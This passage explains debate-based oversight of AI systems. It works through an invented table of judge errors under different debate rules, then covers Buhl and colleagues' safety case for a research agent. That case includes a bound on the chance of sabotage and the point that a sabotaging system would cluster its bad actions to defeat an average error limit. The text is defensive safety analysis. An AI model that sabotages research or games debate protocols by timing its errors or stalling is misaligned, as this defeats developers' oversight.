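| Rules | Depth limit | Challenges allowed per claim | Valid objections lost: sub-claim / inference / wording (out of 100 each) | Debates stalled (out of 600) | Flawed arguments accepted (out of 300) | Sound arguments rejected (out of 300) |
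|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 / 9 / 31 | 38 | 52 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 / 8 / 11 | 45 | 33 | 13 |
| C | 3 | No limit | 9 / 15 / 14 | 120 | 45 | 30 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 3 / 2 / 9 | 18 | 24 | 14 |
| E (Bob speaks last) | 6 | 2 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 17 | 17 | 47 |

Rows A and B of the table differ only in the cap on challenges. Allowing a second challenge reduces the number of lost wording objections from 31 to 11 and hardly affects the other two types. This is probably because an honest debater needs one challenge to ask what "leaves" means and another to attack the answer. The second challenge adds only seven stalled debates.

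Removing the cap, as in C, nearly triples the number of stalled debates. Debates in C also lose more valid objections than those in B, because repeated questions use up the rounds that the honest debater needed. In this case, a rule against repetition protects valid objections.

Doubling the depth limit, from B to D, reduces lost inference objections from 8 to 2. With only 100 arguments of each type, that difference could just barely be chance, so the designer should test more arguments before relying on it. The drop from 11 to 9 in lost wording objections is not, by itself, evidence of an effect.

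E loses the fewest valid objections and accepts the fewest flawed arguments, but it rejects 47 sound arguments, more than three times as many as D. This happens because Bob can make a baseless objection that Alice never gets to answer. These rejections account for most of E's 64 wrong verdicts. A also produces 64, mostly by accepting flawed arguments, while D produces 38.

Half of the arguments in the test are flawed, probably far more than in real use. If only one in ten were flawed, A would give the wrong verdict 5.3% of the time and D 5.0%, even though A accepts more than twice as many flawed arguments as D. When flawed arguments are rare, a rule can exclude many valid objections and still have a low overall error rate.

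### How low the error rate has to be

The right limit on errors depends on what the trained system will do. Buhl and colleagues discuss an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. In their safety case sketch, debate training must first reduce the agent's mistakes to a small fraction of its answers and actions. Continued training during use must then keep that fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε. Finally, the developer must show that an agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

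The sketch gives no value for ε and leaves open how much systematic error by human judges would be low enough. It does say what the limit depends on. Suppose the agent takes *n* actions before the developers reset the data centre, and that sabotaging the research would take at least *Z* bad ones. The average number of bad actions per run is at most *n*ε. Each successful sabotage uses up at least *Z* of them, so the chance of sabotage in any one run is at most

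*n*ε/*Z*.

In a hypothetical run of 200 actions where sabotage takes 5 bad ones, an error rate ε of 1% allows up to a 40% chance of sabotage. To keep that chance at or below 1%, ε can be at most 0.025%, or one action in 4,000.

The limit would be about 0.6% if mistakes occurred independently, because five would then rarely fall in the same run. But a system trying to sabotage the research would group its bad actions together. The sketch treats every error as the worst possible one, since nobody can tell where the judge's mistakes are or what they would cause. The stricter limit fits that assumption better.

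A test can't easily confirm an error rate this low. Even if they find no mistakes, designers must check about 12,000 randomly sampled actions to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.025%. Few subjects other than maths and programming have that many tasks with reliable answers. The sketch also applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable. If a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, *Z* is 1, and a low average error rate offers little protection.

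The wrong verdicts in the invented table differ from ε, which measures the trained system's own mistakes. A judge's recurring errors do more harm in training than random ones, so the designer should also repeat the debates that ended in a wrong verdict to see which errors recur. Under D, the judge accepted 24 of 300 flawed arguments. If 15 of those 24 (5% of the 300) fool the judge nearly every time, they are more worrying than the other nine.

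Buhl and colleagues also propose debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Under D, a sound argument fails a debate 4.7% of the time, so a sound paper would have about a 38% chance of failing at least one of ten debates. Ten debates would catch nearly every flaw that fools the judge only occasionally, but would miss flaws that fool it every time.

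Stalled debates can be less dangerous than wrong verdicts. If the protocol gives no answer when a debate stalls, the developers lose some useful work but don't act on a false claim. The designer can then accept more stalls to lose fewer valid objections, as in the change from A to B. This is safe only if the debaters get no reward for stalling.
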